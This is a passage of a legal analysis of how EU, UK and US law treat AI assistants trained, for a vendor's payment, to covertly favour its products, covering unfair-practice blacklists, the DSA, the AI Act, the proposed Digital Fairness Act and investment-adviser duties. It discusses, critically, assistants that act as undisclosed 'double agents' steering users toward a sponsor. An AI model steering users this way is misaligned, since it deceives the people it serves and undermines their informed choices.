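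Business users in Europe have some protection. A separate EU directive bans advertising that misleads businesses, and Germany's unfair competition act extends the rule on hidden commercial intent to business customers. But a general assistant uses the same weights for everyone, so a regulator could build its case on private users. Suppose a private person asks the assistant which software to use for household accounts.

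### A blacklist and a general test

Annex I of the directive is a blacklist of practices that are unfair in all circumstances. A regulator only has to prove that the business engaged in a listed practice. For any other practice, the regulator must also show that the practice was likely to make the average consumer take a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have taken.

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, interprets that term broadly. In *Trento Sviluppo* (2013), it held that the term covers the decision to enter a shop as well as the decision to buy. A decision to follow a link to the vendor's website would presumably count too.

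Proving an effect on the average consumer could still be difficult. Few people in Salvi and colleagues' experiment changed their minds when they learned which books were sponsored, so a developer could argue that the average consumer would make the same choice anyway. This evidence would help a developer less in the United States, where the FTC only needs to show an effect on a significant minority of consumers. But a court applying the EU test can use its own judgement about how the average consumer would react, because the test isn't statistical. The developer's argument is irrelevant if the practice is on the blacklist.

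### Is one recommendation a ranking?

Under point 11a of the blacklist, a business that provides search results in response to a consumer's online search query must clearly disclose any paid advertisement or "payment specifically for achieving higher ranking". The amended *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* defines ranking as "the relative prominence given to products", "irrespective of the technological means used". The preamble to the 2019 directive mentions ratings and visual highlights among the ways to give a product prominence, so a ranking does not have to be a numbered list.

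An answer that names three products but spends most of its length on one gives that product more prominence. If an answer names only one product, the developer could argue that there is nothing to rank. The Digital Markets Act (2022), which regulates the largest platforms, defines ranking in similar words but adds that the definition applies even if the service presents only one result. The consumer directive has no such addition, which lends some support to the argument that its definition requires at least two results.

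The added words probably only confirm what "relative prominence" already meant. A voice assistant that reads out a single product promotes it more strongly than a page that lists it first of ten. In its 2020 guidelines on a related regulation, the European Commission described ranking as essentially "a form of data-driven, algorithmic decision-making", and a model that picks one accounting product out of several fits that description.

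The preference is statistical, so nobody can tell which recommendations the payment changed. This is a lesser problem, because point 11a applies whether or not the payment succeeded in each search. If a shop pays a search engine to add a bonus to its score, the engine has to disclose the payment even when the shop would have come first without the bonus.

### Is a chat question a search query?

A question to a chatbot easily counts as a query, which the directive describes elsewhere as "a keyword, phrase or other input". It is less clear whether the answer counts as a search result. The preamble to the 2019 directive gives marketplaces, search engines and comparison websites as examples of services with a search function, and all of them search a collection of pages or offers.

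When the assistant looks up web pages and then recommends a product, it has carried out a search. The preference in its weights has influenced its choice among the products it found, so point 11a very probably applies. If the assistant answers from its weights alone, it has not searched anything in the ordinary sense. The phrase about technological means is part of the definition of ranking, not of search, so it doesn't settle whether point 11a applies in that case.

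Answers from the weights alone may well be common, since Claude never searched the web in Parikh's spot check. If point 11a covered only answers based on a live search, the developer's duty would depend on whether the assistant searched, which many users do not notice. Someone could ask the same question twice and get a disclosure only the second time, because the assistant searched only then.

A court that focused on the rule's purpose would want to avoid this result. The rule exists because prominent placement strongly influences what people buy, and a single confident recommendation may influence them more than a high position on a page. But courts also have reason to be careful with the blacklist. It bans practices regardless of their effects, so businesses need to know in advance what is on it, and courts can still apply the general test to everything else.

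The European Commission's page *Unfair commercial practices directive* lists the transparency of search results among the topics in its guidance on the directive. The guidance dates from December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT's release, so it is of limited help with assistants that answer without searching.

### What counts as payment?

Under point 11a, a payment can be direct or indirect. The preamble to the 2019 directive gives an example of indirect payment, a higher commission per sale that leads specifically to a higher ranking. An ordinary listing fee or subscription does not count unless the parties intend it to raise the ranking. The accounting vendor's payment counts because it paid only for a higher recommendation rate.

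The leading case on payment without money is *Peek & Cloppenburg* (2021), which concerns point 11 of the blacklist, the ban on undisclosed paid editorial content. The case note *#Paidpartnership Means More than Money* gives the facts. The fashion magazine Grazia invited its readers to a night of private shopping at a German department store and printed pictures of goods that would be on sale. The store paid the magazine no money but supplied the pictures, which were protected by copyright. A separate company that also traded as Peek & Cloppenburg sued the store's owner.

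The Court of Justice held that a business has paid for editorial content if it provides anything with an asset value and there is a definite link between what it provides and the publication. Free use of pictures was enough. Point 11a is worded differently, but a court would probably take a similarly broad view of payment there.

| What the vendor provides | Is it a payment under this test? |
|---|---|
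| Money for fine-tuning that favours its product | Yes |
| 50,000 worked bookkeeping problems, in return for a promise of more recommendations | Very probably, since the problems have a value and the promise supplies the link |
| The same problems, in the hope of more recommendations | Doubtful, because the link is weak |
| The same problems, published for anyone to use | Almost certainly not |

The third case is the hardest. Grazia used the store's pictures in the article that promoted the store, so the link between the pictures and the promotion was obvious. A developer that trains on bookkeeping problems donated by a vendor may not know whether they will affect its assistant's recommendations, and the first affected answer may come months later. A regulator would look for emails or contract terms showing that both the vendor and the developer expected the training to favour the vendor.

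The ruling also matters for publishers that license their archives to an AI company. A publisher that accepts a lower fee in return for more prominent display has arguably paid for the display with the money it gave up.

### Are the answers paid editorial content?

Point 11 prohibits using editorial content in the media to promote a product if a business has paid for the promotion and the content doesn't make this clear. The rule resembles the FTC's policy on disguised advertising. An assistant's answer is similar to a magazine's product guide in that readers of both expect independent advice. But the directive doesn't define "editorial content" or "the media", and a court may be reluctant to include text that a model writes for one person in a private conversation.

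If a developer argued in an American court that training its assistant was an exercise of editorial judgement, it would find it awkward to deny in Europe that the assistant's answers are editorial content.

Point 11 is most useful against the vendor, which paid for the promotion. It is less certain that the directive binds the company that publishes the promotion. In *RLvS* (2013), a free German newspaper printed sponsored articles without the label that local law required. The Court of Justice held that nobody could rely on the directive against the newspaper's publisher, because the articles promoted other companies' products. Member states could still use their own laws to require publishers to label such articles.

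There are two good arguments against a developer that cites *RLvS* to say it is promoting the vendor's software, not its own assistant. First, the directive treats anyone who acts on behalf of a business as a trader, and preparing training examples to a vendor's order looks much more like acting on its behalf than selling space in a newspaper does. Second, the hidden payment affects how the developer's own product appears to consumers. People use an assistant partly because they think its advice is independent, and some might choose a different one if they knew about the payment. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission issues updated guidance*, a law firm's summary, likewise explains that a platform that counts as a trader must make sure its own commercial practices comply when it promotes products to consumers.

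### Hidden commercial intent

Article 7(2) of the directive avoids most of these problems of definition. A business makes a misleading omission if it fails to identify the commercial intent of a practice, that intent is not already apparent from the context, and the omission is likely to affect the average consumer's decisions. The practice does not have to involve a search or editorial content.

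Nothing in the context of the running example reveals commercial intent. An assistant that shows labelled advertisements elsewhere might mislead people even more, because the labels suggest that unlabelled content is independent.

The effect on consumers' decisions is the main thing left to prove. The directive protects people's ability to make an informed decision, even if they end up with a good product. This weakens the argument, which the developer might also make in the United States, that nobody loses by choosing the vendor's product. Under the broad reading in *Trento Sviluppo*, a decision not to look at a second product would probably count as a decision the directive covers. In *Compass Banca* (2024), the Court also accepted that biases can impair the judgement of an average consumer, who is reasonably observant but need not be perfectly rational. A regulator could use this to explain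 why ordinary people trust a fluent answer without asking who paid for it.

Article 6 covers false statements about sponsorship and about the motives for a commercial practice, so a regulator could act on a broken promise like OpenAI's, much as the FTC could.

### The duty to explain a ranking

Article 7(4a) applies to services that let consumers search for products from different sellers. These services must explain the main parameters that determine the ranking, and their relative importance, in a section that users can easily reach from the results. "Parameter" here means a factor such as price or customer rating, not a model weight, which engineers also call a parameter.

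A language model doesn't have a list of factors with a fixed importance, so a developer would struggle to give this explanation in full. But the developer would know that payment was one of the factors, and leaving it out would make the explanation misleading. The duty would suit a shopping assistant that helps people choose among many sellers' offers. It less clearly covers a general assistant, which discusses many subjects besides products.

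Search engines are exempt from Article 7(4a) because they have a similar duty under Article 5 of the Platform-to-Business Regulation (2019). They must publish the main parameters of their rankings. If companies can pay to influence the ranking, the search engine must also describe how, and what effect payment has. The developer in the running example could describe the effect of payment by publishing the rise in the vendor's share of recommendations.

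Of these laws, this duty comes closest to requiring a figure for the effect of payment. It applies only to services that search, in principle, all websites, and to platforms through which businesses offer goods or services to consumers. It therefore doesn't cover an assistant without web access, and the provider of an assistant with web access could argue that it covers only the answers for which the assistant used the web.

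The duty may also end, because in November 2025 the Commission proposed to repeal the regulation as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package intended to simplify EU digital law. A repeal could leave search engines without an equivalent duty, since the consumer directive exempts them.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

The Digital Services Act (2022) has detailed rules on advertising, but they apply mainly to online platforms. Under Article 26, platforms must mark each advertisement and identify the company behind it and whoever paid for it. Article 27 requires them to explain the main parameters of their recommendation systems in their terms and conditions.

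The act defines an online platform as a service that stores information its users supply and makes it available to the public at their request, as a social network does. An assistant that writes a private answer for one user does not do this, so Articles 26 and 27 probably do not apply to it. Even if they did, Article 26 would fit the running example badly, because the act defines an advertisement as information that a platform presents in return for payment to promote it, and the accounting vendor did not submit any information to present.

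On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine", a separate category under the Digital Services Act for search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to the announcement, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, ChatGPT must meet the additional duties by January 2027. These include assessing and reducing "systemic" risks, such as those to elections, public security and fundamental rights.

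ChatGPT's DSA designation is based on its search function, which had 159.1 million users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that most people experience ChatGPT as a chat, which does not necessarily search the web, so the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service". The designation does not appear to separate search from chat. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat is arguably at least a "related system", which OpenAI would have to include in its risk assessment.

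That assessment might need to cover paid preferences. The fundamental rights the act mentions include a high level of consumer protection, and a company has to consider how the design of its algorithms and its systems for selecting advertisements contribute to the risks. One accounting vendor's contract is hardly a systemic risk, but a developer that sold preferences in dozens of product categories, to an audience of this size, would find it much harder to leave them out of the assessment.

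OpenAI will also have to publish a searchable archive of its advertisements. This will help outsiders study the labelled ads, but OpenAI could list them all without mentioning a company that had paid for training. The designation also does not make ChatGPT an online platform, so it does not make Articles 26 and 27 apply.

Vermeulen and Lemoine think the Commission may next designate ChatGPT as a "gatekeeper" under the Digital Markets Act. Gatekeepers must not favour their own products in rankings. This rule would help if ChatGPT favoured another OpenAI product, but the accounting vendor is a separate company.

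### What the AI Act leaves out

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act (2024) sounds like a rule against hidden preferences. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. A regulator has to prove each of the following:

1. The system uses such a technique.
2. The technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
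3. As a result, someone takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

Training an assistant to secretly favour a company could be a deceptive technique. The running example fails at the fourth step, because a user who ends up with suitable accounting software has suffered no significant harm. The result might be different if an assistant steered people with serious debts towards an expensive loan, and separate rules on credit advice could also apply in that case. The act's preamble says that lawful, common advertising practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation. A developer that had broken consumer law could not rely on this exception, but the regulator would still have to prove significant harm.

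Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies to make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and to mark certain AI-generated content so that software can detect it. A company can do both and still conceal who paid for its assistant's training. The Digital Omnibus proposals would have given companies more time to comply with some of the act's duties, including the marking of content by existing systems, but they added nothing about payment.

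### The Digital Fairness Act

On November 11, 2026 the Commission proposed to replace the consumer directive with a regulation, which would apply directly in all 27 member states. The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) states that the directive's substance would carry over, including the blacklisted practices. It would therefore probably remain uncertain whether an assistant's answer is a search result.

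The proposal also contains new rules, some of which could apply to a paid preference. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) goes through them article by article. Article 10 would ban traders from designing or operating online interfaces in a way that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". The Digital Services Act already has a similar ban, but it applies only to online platforms and excludes practices that the consumer directive covers. The new ban would apply to every trader with an online interface, including an assistant's deployer.

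The deployer would probably argue that an interface is the page with its buttons and menus, and does not include a preference in the weights. A regulator could reply that users operate an assistant through conversation, so a model that secretly favours a sponsor makes the interface deceptive. The deployer's reading is at least plausible, because the ban is aimed mainly at "dark patterns", such as fake notifications and complicated ways of refusing an offer. The Commission would be able to add patterns to the blacklist without new legislation, which could let it settle the question, but only if a hidden paid preference counts as a pattern of interface design.

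Article 11 would require influencers to label each paid communication as an "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration", and would require the brands that pay them to make sure they do. The definition of an influencer covers traders who use "their popularity among their audience" to promote products in return for payment. The article would probably not apply to an assistant's deployer, even one with a large audience, because people consult an assistant more for information than out of admiration for the company behind it. If it did apply, the deployer could comply by labelling every answer that recommends the vendor.

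The most relevant new rules are in Articles 26 and 27 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act, which cover automated systems that make contracts for consumers. According to *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, an article by Dolejš in the Czech magazine CIOtrends, companies offering these systems would have to let consumers choose whether to confirm every contract, only certain kinds of contract, or none. The companies would also have an information duty, which is meant to stop AI agents from becoming "double agents". Christoph Busch, a law professor whose work the Commission relied on, considers these articles the most innovative part of the proposal.

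"Double agent" describes an assistant that advises a user while serving a vendor well, but the rules apply to software that can take decisions and act with legal effect, and the assistant in the running example only gives advice. The rules would probably apply if the developer let it take out a subscription to the accounting software, even if the user had to approve each purchase. This would be odd, because an assistant that only recommends the software and leaves the user to click "buy" can influence the choice just as much.

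Academics who reviewed the proposal on the day it was published leave open whether it would give consumers a high level of protection in relation to AI agents (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*). In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that the proposal still expects people to protect themselves from practices that companies design and profit from. Her main example is addictive features, for which companies would largely have to provide an off switch. Her objection is stronger for paid preferences, because users can't switch off a preference they don't know about.

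The proposal would also strengthen enforcement. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, any breach of the new digital rules would automatically count as unfair, and the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for infringements that affect much of the EU. The proposal is not yet law, because the Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on a text, which would apply 12 months after entering into force.

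### The United Kingdom

The UK's current rules on unfair commercial practices are in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 and took effect in April 2025. They derive from the EU directive and keep much of its structure, including a blacklist and a general test. But the UK left the EU before the directive's 2019 amendments applied, and its blacklist has no counterpart to point 11a. The blacklist still bans undisclosed paid editorial content, though, as in the EU, it is unclear whether this covers an assistant.

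A UK regulator would therefore rely mainly on the general rule against misleading omissions, which covers failing to identify commercial intent. It would have to show that the omission was likely to affect the average consumer's decisions, but it would not have to establish what counts as a search. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces the act, used the earlier version of this law against hotel-booking sites that did not explain how commission affected their rankings.

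The UK act is clearer than the EU directive about who must comply. Its definition of a commercial practice includes promoting another trader's product to a consumer, so the developer could not use the newspaper publisher's argument from *RLvS*. The act defines consumers as people acting wholly or mainly outside their business. A freelancer who asks about software mostly for household use would therefore qualify. A restaurant owner asking for the business would have to rely on separate regulations about misleading marketing to businesses.

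In March 2026 the CMA published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, guidance for businesses that lists recommending products among the agents' uses. RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, a law firm's summary, says the guidance isn't legally binding, but a business is responsible for its AI agent in the same way as for a human one. If a salesperson secretly took money from a brand to recommend its products, the shop's customers would be misled in the same way as the users in the running example.

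The law firm Pinsent Masons adds that businesses are accountable for what their agents do even when another company supplied them. A deployer that rents a model could therefore be accountable for its paid preferences without knowing that a vendor paid for some of its training. Such a deployer would probably not be liable under the FTC's Endorsement Guides, so the CMA's approach gives deployers more reason to ask developers about payments before signing a contract. The CMA also expects businesses to train and test their agents for compliance with consumer law, and to keep monitoring them. Doing so might show a deployer that its assistant recommends one vendor unusually often, though that alone would not establish whether anyone had paid.

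Cripps' *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), another law firm's commentary, takes the CMA's guidance and accompanying research paper as a sign that the regulator will watch AI agents more closely. Some of the concern in the UK is about self-preferencing. Greenberg Traurig's *AI and consumer markets* mentions the risk that a few companies controlling the underlying models or operating systems will favour their own agents. The CMA's guidance could also cover payments from third parties, but its advice that customers should know when they are dealing with AI has the same limitation as Article 50 of the AI Act.

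| Rule | Whom it binds | Does it cover the trained preference? | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU blacklist, point 11a: paid ranking | Provider of the search function | Very probably if the assistant searches; uncertain if it answers from its weights | Is an answer without a search a "search result"? |
| EU blacklist, point 11: paid editorial content | Mainly the vendor | Possibly | Are the answers "editorial content in the media"? |
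| EU directive, Article 7(2): hidden commercial intent | Vendor, and probably developer and deployer | Probably | Would the average consumer decide differently? |
| EU directive, Article 7(4a): ranking parameters | Product search services other than search engines | Possibly, for a shopping assistant | Is a general assistant such a service? |
| Platform-to-Business Regulation, Article 5 | Search engines and intermediary platforms | Probably, for answers based on a search | Proposed repeal; answers from the weights |
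| Digital Services Act, Articles 26 and 27 | Online platforms | Probably not | An assistant does not publish users' content |
| Digital Services Act, risk assessment | Very large services, including ChatGPT from January 2027 | Indirectly | Is the chat covered, and is the risk systemic? |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a): manipulation | Companies that supply or use the system | Very unlikely | No significant harm |
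| AI Act, Article 50: transparency | Companies that supply or use the system | No | Concerns the use of AI, not payment |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 (proposed) | Traders with an online interface | Possibly | Is a model's preference part of the interface? |
| Digital Fairness Act, Articles 26 and 27 (proposed) | Companies offering agents that make contracts | Only if the assistant can buy | The assistant only gives advice |
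| UK act of 2024: misleading omissions | Traders, including those promoting others' products | Probably | Would the average consumer decide differently? |

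## When does an assistant owe the loyalty expected of a financial adviser?

In the United States, the company behind an assistant owes a financial adviser's loyalty if its business is giving people paid, personal advice about securities, such as shares and funds. A robo-adviser, which manages investments with software, clearly meets this test. A general assistant might also meet it when users describe their finances and ask what to buy. Where the duty applies, the company must address the conflict of interest and give advice in the client's best interest, even if it labels paid recommendations "sponsored".

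Accounting software is not a security, so the running example falls outside these rules. Suppose instead the vendor runs an index fund and pays for the same training. On questions where several funds would suit the user equally well, the training raises the share of answers recommending the vendor's fund from 22% to 41%, and everything the assistant says about the fund is true.

### Advice with two masters

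The duty comes from the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Capital Gains Research Bureau, Inc.* (1963). A firm mailed a monthly investment report to about 5,000 subscribers, who paid $18 a year. Six times in 1960, without telling subscribers, it bought shares shortly before recommending them as long-term investments, then sold them at a profit a few days later, after the price had risen.

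The lower courts refused to order the firm to disclose the practice, because the SEC had not shown that the firm meant to harm its clients or that they had lost money. The Supreme Court reversed, reasoning that Congress had wanted to "eliminate, or at least to expose, all conflicts of interest" that might incline an adviser, "consciously or unconsciously", to give advice that was not disinterested. The firm replied that it honestly believed in its recommendations, but the Court thought this irrelevant because clients need to know whether their adviser is serving "two masters" before they can judge the advice.

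This reasoning fits language models well, because a regulator would only need to show that the developer had an interest that could influence the advice. The regulator would not have to show that anyone at the developer wanted a particular user to buy the vendor's fund, or that the model had anything like a motive.

The Court also cited *Ridgely v. Keene*, a 1909 New York case that is even closer to the fund example. The publisher of an investment service took money to persuade subscribers to buy a certain stock, then argued that he had honestly expected them to profit. The New York court called his belief "wholly immaterial" and his conduct "a palpable fraud".

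The SEC explained what the duty requires today in the SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019). Under the duty of care, an adviser has to find out about a client's finances and goals and reasonably believe that its advice serves them. Under the duty of loyalty, it must not put its own interests ahead of the client's. An adviser with a conflict of interest has to work through four requirements:

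1. It must eliminate the conflict or disclose it fully and fairly.
2. The disclosure must be specific enough for the client to understand the conflict and accept or reject it.
3. If the adviser can't explain the conflict well enough for that, it should eliminate the conflict, or reduce it to something the client can understand.
4. Even if the client consents, the advice must be in the client's best interest.

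A client can consent by staying with the adviser after the disclosure, and the adviser doesn't have to check that each client understood it. But the adviser can't rely on a client's consent if it knew, or should have known, that the client didn't understand.

An adviser that already has a conflict must say so, because a vague warning that it "may" have one isn't full and fair disclosure. The SEC took action against the Robare Group, an advisory firm, for saying that it might receive a type of compensation when it already had an arrangement to receive it. A note in an assistant's settings that "partners may influence some recommendations" would fail for the same reason.

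It is less clear whether a precise disclosure would be enough for a preference in the weights. Ordinary investors can understand that a fund company paid their adviser, and many already accept that advisers earn commissions. But they would also have to understand that the payment changed some recommendations and not others, and that nobody can tell them which. The SEC acknowledges that complex conflicts may be hard to explain to retail clients in specific and understandable terms. If a paid preference is such a conflict, the adviser would have to reduce it, perhaps by having separate software choose the fund and using the model only to explain the choice.

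The fourth requirement matters most when the vendor's fund is worse than its rivals. Suppose it charges 0.5% a year and an otherwise identical fund charges 0.1%. On savings of $50,000, the client would pay an extra $200 a year for nothing. The client's consent would not justify recommending the vendor's fund. If the funds are equally good, an adviser that disclosed the payment and obtained consent has a reasonable case that it met its duty.

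An adviser cannot waive its fiduciary duty by contract. It can agree with the client on what service it will provide, but a statement that it "will not act as a fiduciary" is inconsistent with the Investment Advisers Act. Many assistants tell users that they do not give financial advice. That disclaimer could help a company argue that it is not an adviser, but if the company is one, the disclaimer does not release it from the duty.

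### Is a general assistant an investment adviser?

The Act defines an investment adviser as someone who, "for compensation, engages in the business of advising others" about securities, either directly or through publications.

**Compensation** is the easier part to establish. SEC staff have long taken it to mean any economic benefit, including one from somebody other than the client. A user's subscription and the fund vendor's payment would probably both qualify. Even if the assistant is free, the vendor's payment, which creates the conflict, could help make the company an adviser.

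**The business of advising** is more open to dispute, because a developer could say that it offers a general assistant and that investment questions are a tiny part of what people ask. But a popular assistant would still give a lot of investment advice, and a developer that sells influence over fund recommendations can hardly claim that they are not part of its business. The Act excludes lawyers, accountants, engineers and teachers whose investment advice is incidental to their profession, but it has no similar exclusion for software companies.

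The developer's best defence is that it resembles a publisher. The Act excludes the publisher of any "bona fide" newspaper or financial publication of "general and regular circulation". In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the SEC tried to stop Lowe from publishing investment newsletters after it had revoked his company's registration as an adviser. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the newsletters fell within the exclusion because Congress had mainly wanted to regulate personal advice.

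| | Lowe's newsletters | A general assistant in the fund example |
|---|---|---|
| Is the advice personal? | No, every subscriber got the same text | Often, because it responds to the user's age, savings and plans |
| Is it disinterested? | Yes, nobody suggested that Lowe was promoting his own holdings | No, the fund vendor paid for it |
| Is it regular? | Yes, at least on the advertised schedule | No, it answers whenever someone asks |

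An assistant that lists cheap index funds on request is providing something like a newsletter. If the user says she is 34, has $20,000 saved and wants to retire at 60, the assistant fits its answer to her, which is much closer to what the Court called "personalized advice attuned to a client's concerns". A lower court had also barred Lowe from running a "hot line" for subscribers who wanted personal advice, and he did not challenge that part of the ruling. An assistant that answers questions about a user's own savings is more like the hot line than the newsletter.

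The developer could reply that Congress had in mind advisers who know their clients for years, whereas a chat may last two minutes. The many references to trust and confidence in the Act's history give this argument some support. But the SEC also applies the duty to an adviser who writes a single financial plan for a one-time fee, so a short relationship is not a complete defence.

The developer could lose the exclusion because of the payment, even when its answers are impersonal. The majority in *Lowe* thought that a bona fide publication would contain "disinterested commentary and analysis", unlike the promotional material of a "tout". Three justices disagreed, saying that nothing in the Act makes a publisher's status depend on whether its advice is disinterested. They added that the SEC could find out whether a publisher was disinterested only by making it reveal its holdings, but had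 no power under the Act to demand this from someone it did not already know to be an adviser. By the same reasoning, the SEC could not make a developer reveal a secret contract that was the main evidence that it was an adviser.

A paid preference for a fund could still be illegal even if the assistant's developer is not an adviser. The majority pointed out that the SEC had used its general rule against securities fraud on a newsletter publisher. Section 17(b) of the Securities Act of 1933 applies more directly, and it covers people who are not advisers. Anyone who publishes a description of a security in return for payment from its issuer, an underwriter or a dealer must disclose the payment and the amount. In 2022 the SEC used this rule against Kim Kardashian, who had not disclosed a $250,000 payment for promoting a crypto token on Instagram. The rule doesn't require loyalty, so a developer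 could comply by disclosing the payment.

### Assistants run by financial firms

Many of these doubts disappear when a registered adviser offers the assistant. The SEC states that robo-advisers are subject to every requirement of the Advisers Act. A robo-adviser that took the fund vendor's money to train its own chatbot would have to meet all four requirements above.

The case is harder to judge if the robo-adviser rents a model and doesn't know that the developer took the money. The robo-adviser has received nothing from the vendor, so it has not obviously been disloyal. But it still needs a reasonable basis for believing that its advice serves its clients. An adviser that never asked the developer about payments, and never checked how often the model recommended each fund, would struggle to show that it had one. The SEC can also bring some claims under the Act for negligence alone.

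A bank's assistant is a harder case because the Act's definition of an adviser excludes banks. But when a bank's app recommends funds, the customer may be dealing with an affiliate registered as an adviser or a broker.

Brokers don't have to register as advisers if their advice is "solely incidental" to brokerage, a phrase the SEC clarified in a companion to its 2019 interpretation, according to Morgan Lewis' *Deciphering the SEC's Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers*. Instead they must follow Regulation Best Interest, which took effect in 2020. When recommending a security to a retail customer, a broker must act in the customer's best interest, not put its own interests first, and disclose material facts about its conflicts. It must also reduce incentives that tempt its staff to favour the firm or themselves, and eliminate sales contests and bonuses for selling particular securities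 within a limited period.

The rule on staff incentives refers to natural persons. A broker that gave its sales staff a bonus for recommending the vendor's fund would have to reduce or remove the bonus. If it instead trained a chatbot to make the same recommendations, the rule would not apply, because no employee would have an incentive to reduce. The broker would still have to disclose the arrangement and could not put its own interests ahead of the customer's.

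Stricter rules apply to a smaller group of advisers on retirement savings. Under the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), an adviser that counts as a fiduciary generally can't accept payment from a fund company in connection with its advice without an exemption from the Labor Department. The main dispute has been over who counts as a fiduciary. Under a test from 1975, an adviser must meet all five parts to qualify. It must give investment advice, do so regularly, and tailor the advice to the plan's needs, and there must be a mutual agreement that the advice will be the primary basis for investment decisions, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOL Restores Prior 401(k) Test After Biden Rule Axed* explains.

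The department has twice tried to replace this test. A court struck down its 2016 rule in 2018. In March 2026 two courts in Texas struck down its 2024 rule, and within days the department moved to restore the old test, according to Groom Law Group's *DOL Rolls Back 2024 Fiduciary Rule and 2020 Interpretation of Five-Part Test*. IFEBP's *DOL Vacates 2024 Definition of an Investment Advice Fiduciary* (2026) reported that the change took effect on April 20 and that the department had no plans for a new rulemaking. Sidley's *Employee Benefits and Executive Compensation Update* (2026) adds that the department restored the original text of its main exemption for advisers, without the explanatory preamble.

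The old test matters most for one-time advice about a rollover, which moves savings out of an employer's plan. Whether such advice makes someone a fiduciary has been disputed for more than a decade, according to Bloomberg Government's *401(k) Advisers See Clarity for Now in Fiduciary Rule Rollbacks* (2026). Suppose a user leaving a job asks a general assistant once where to move $300,000. The assistant has not advised this user regularly, and its terms of service probably disclaim any agreement that its answers will be the main basis for a decision. The developer would very likely owe no duty under ERISA, even though this may be the largest financial decision of the user's life. An assistant that remembered the user and reviewed the account every quarter would come much closer to meeting the test.

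### A conflict built into a formula

The SEC has already punished a robo-adviser for a conflict of interest in its software. In 2022, three subsidiaries of the brokerage Charles Schwab agreed to pay $187 million to clients of Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, according to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022). The service charged no advisory fee but made clients keep a pre-set share of their money in cash. Between March 2015 and November 2018, that share ranged from 6% to 29.4%, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC hits Schwab robo-adviser with $187 million fine* (2022). Schwab lent out the cash and kept most of the interest.

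Holding cash can be sensible, but it has a cost. If the formula keeps 12% of a client's $50,000 in cash, or $6,000, and the other investments earn 5 percentage points more than cash, the client earns $300 a year less, the same as paying a 0.6% fee on the whole account.

Schwab told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" set the level of cash in their portfolios. The SEC found that Schwab had set it for business reasons and to make up for charging no fee, according to Bloomberg Law's *Schwab Pays Record $187 Million Fine in Robo-Adviser Case* (2022). Schwab's own analyses showed that clients would earn less for the same risk under most market conditions, as Insurance Journal's *Charles Schwab Subsidiaries to Pay $187 Million to Settle SEC Charges* (2022) reported. The subsidiaries neither admitted nor denied the charges. In a statement quoted in Retirement Income Journal's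 *Robo-advice settlement costs Schwab $185 million* (2022), Schwab said it was proud to let investors avoid an advisory fee in this way and did not hide that it earned revenue.

Clients could see how much cash they held, but the reason they got for it was misleading. Users in the fund example would also see which fund the assistant recommended without learning that the vendor had paid. But the SEC had an easier task because the cash level was a number that someone at Schwab had chosen and analysed. A trained model contains no separate number for its preference, and a developer that wanted to avoid creating evidence might never measure how much the training had changed the model's recommendations.

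Schwab's conflict was also between the firm and its clients, with no outside payment. An adviser's duty still applies, because it covers all interests that might influence the advice. Self-preferencing is hard to classify under the rules on advertising, but under this duty it is another conflict of interest.

### Two withdrawn attempts to regulate steering by software

In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule on conflicts of interest for advisers and brokers that used algorithms or AI to guide investors' behaviour. A firm would have had to check whether its software put the firm's interests ahead of investors' and, if it did, eliminate or neutralise that effect. Disclosure alone would not have been enough. In the fund example, a firm could have complied by retraining the model until the vendor's share fell back to the 22% baseline.

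Financial firms objected that the proposal defined the technology so broadly that an ordinary spreadsheet might qualify. The SEC withdrew it in June 2025, along with 13 other proposals. Advisers and brokers still have their existing duties, but no rule requires them to test their models for conflicts. The proposal would have had little effect on general assistants anyway, because it applied only to firms the SEC already regulates.

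The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer credit, took an approach that fits general assistants better. In a February 2024 circular, it warned operators of comparison tools for loans and credit cards that they could break the law by steering people towards products that paid the operator more. LendEDU's rankings are one such tool. The CFPB relied on a 2010 statute that bans "abusive" practices, including taking unreasonable advantage of a consumer's reasonable reliance on a company to act in the consumer's interests.

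This is similar to a duty of loyalty, but it does not depend on belonging to a profession. If the vendor in the running example sold personal loans, the CFPB would have to show that users reasonably relied on the assistant to act in their interests. A promise of independent answers would be good evidence of this. The developer could point to its disclaimers, though few people would expect an assistant that asks about their income and debts to be working for a lender.

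The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The statute is still in force, so a future CFPB or a state attorney general could still make the argument. Neither could easily use it in the fund example, because the CFPB's powers largely exclude companies that the SEC regulates.

### Commissions in the EU and the UK

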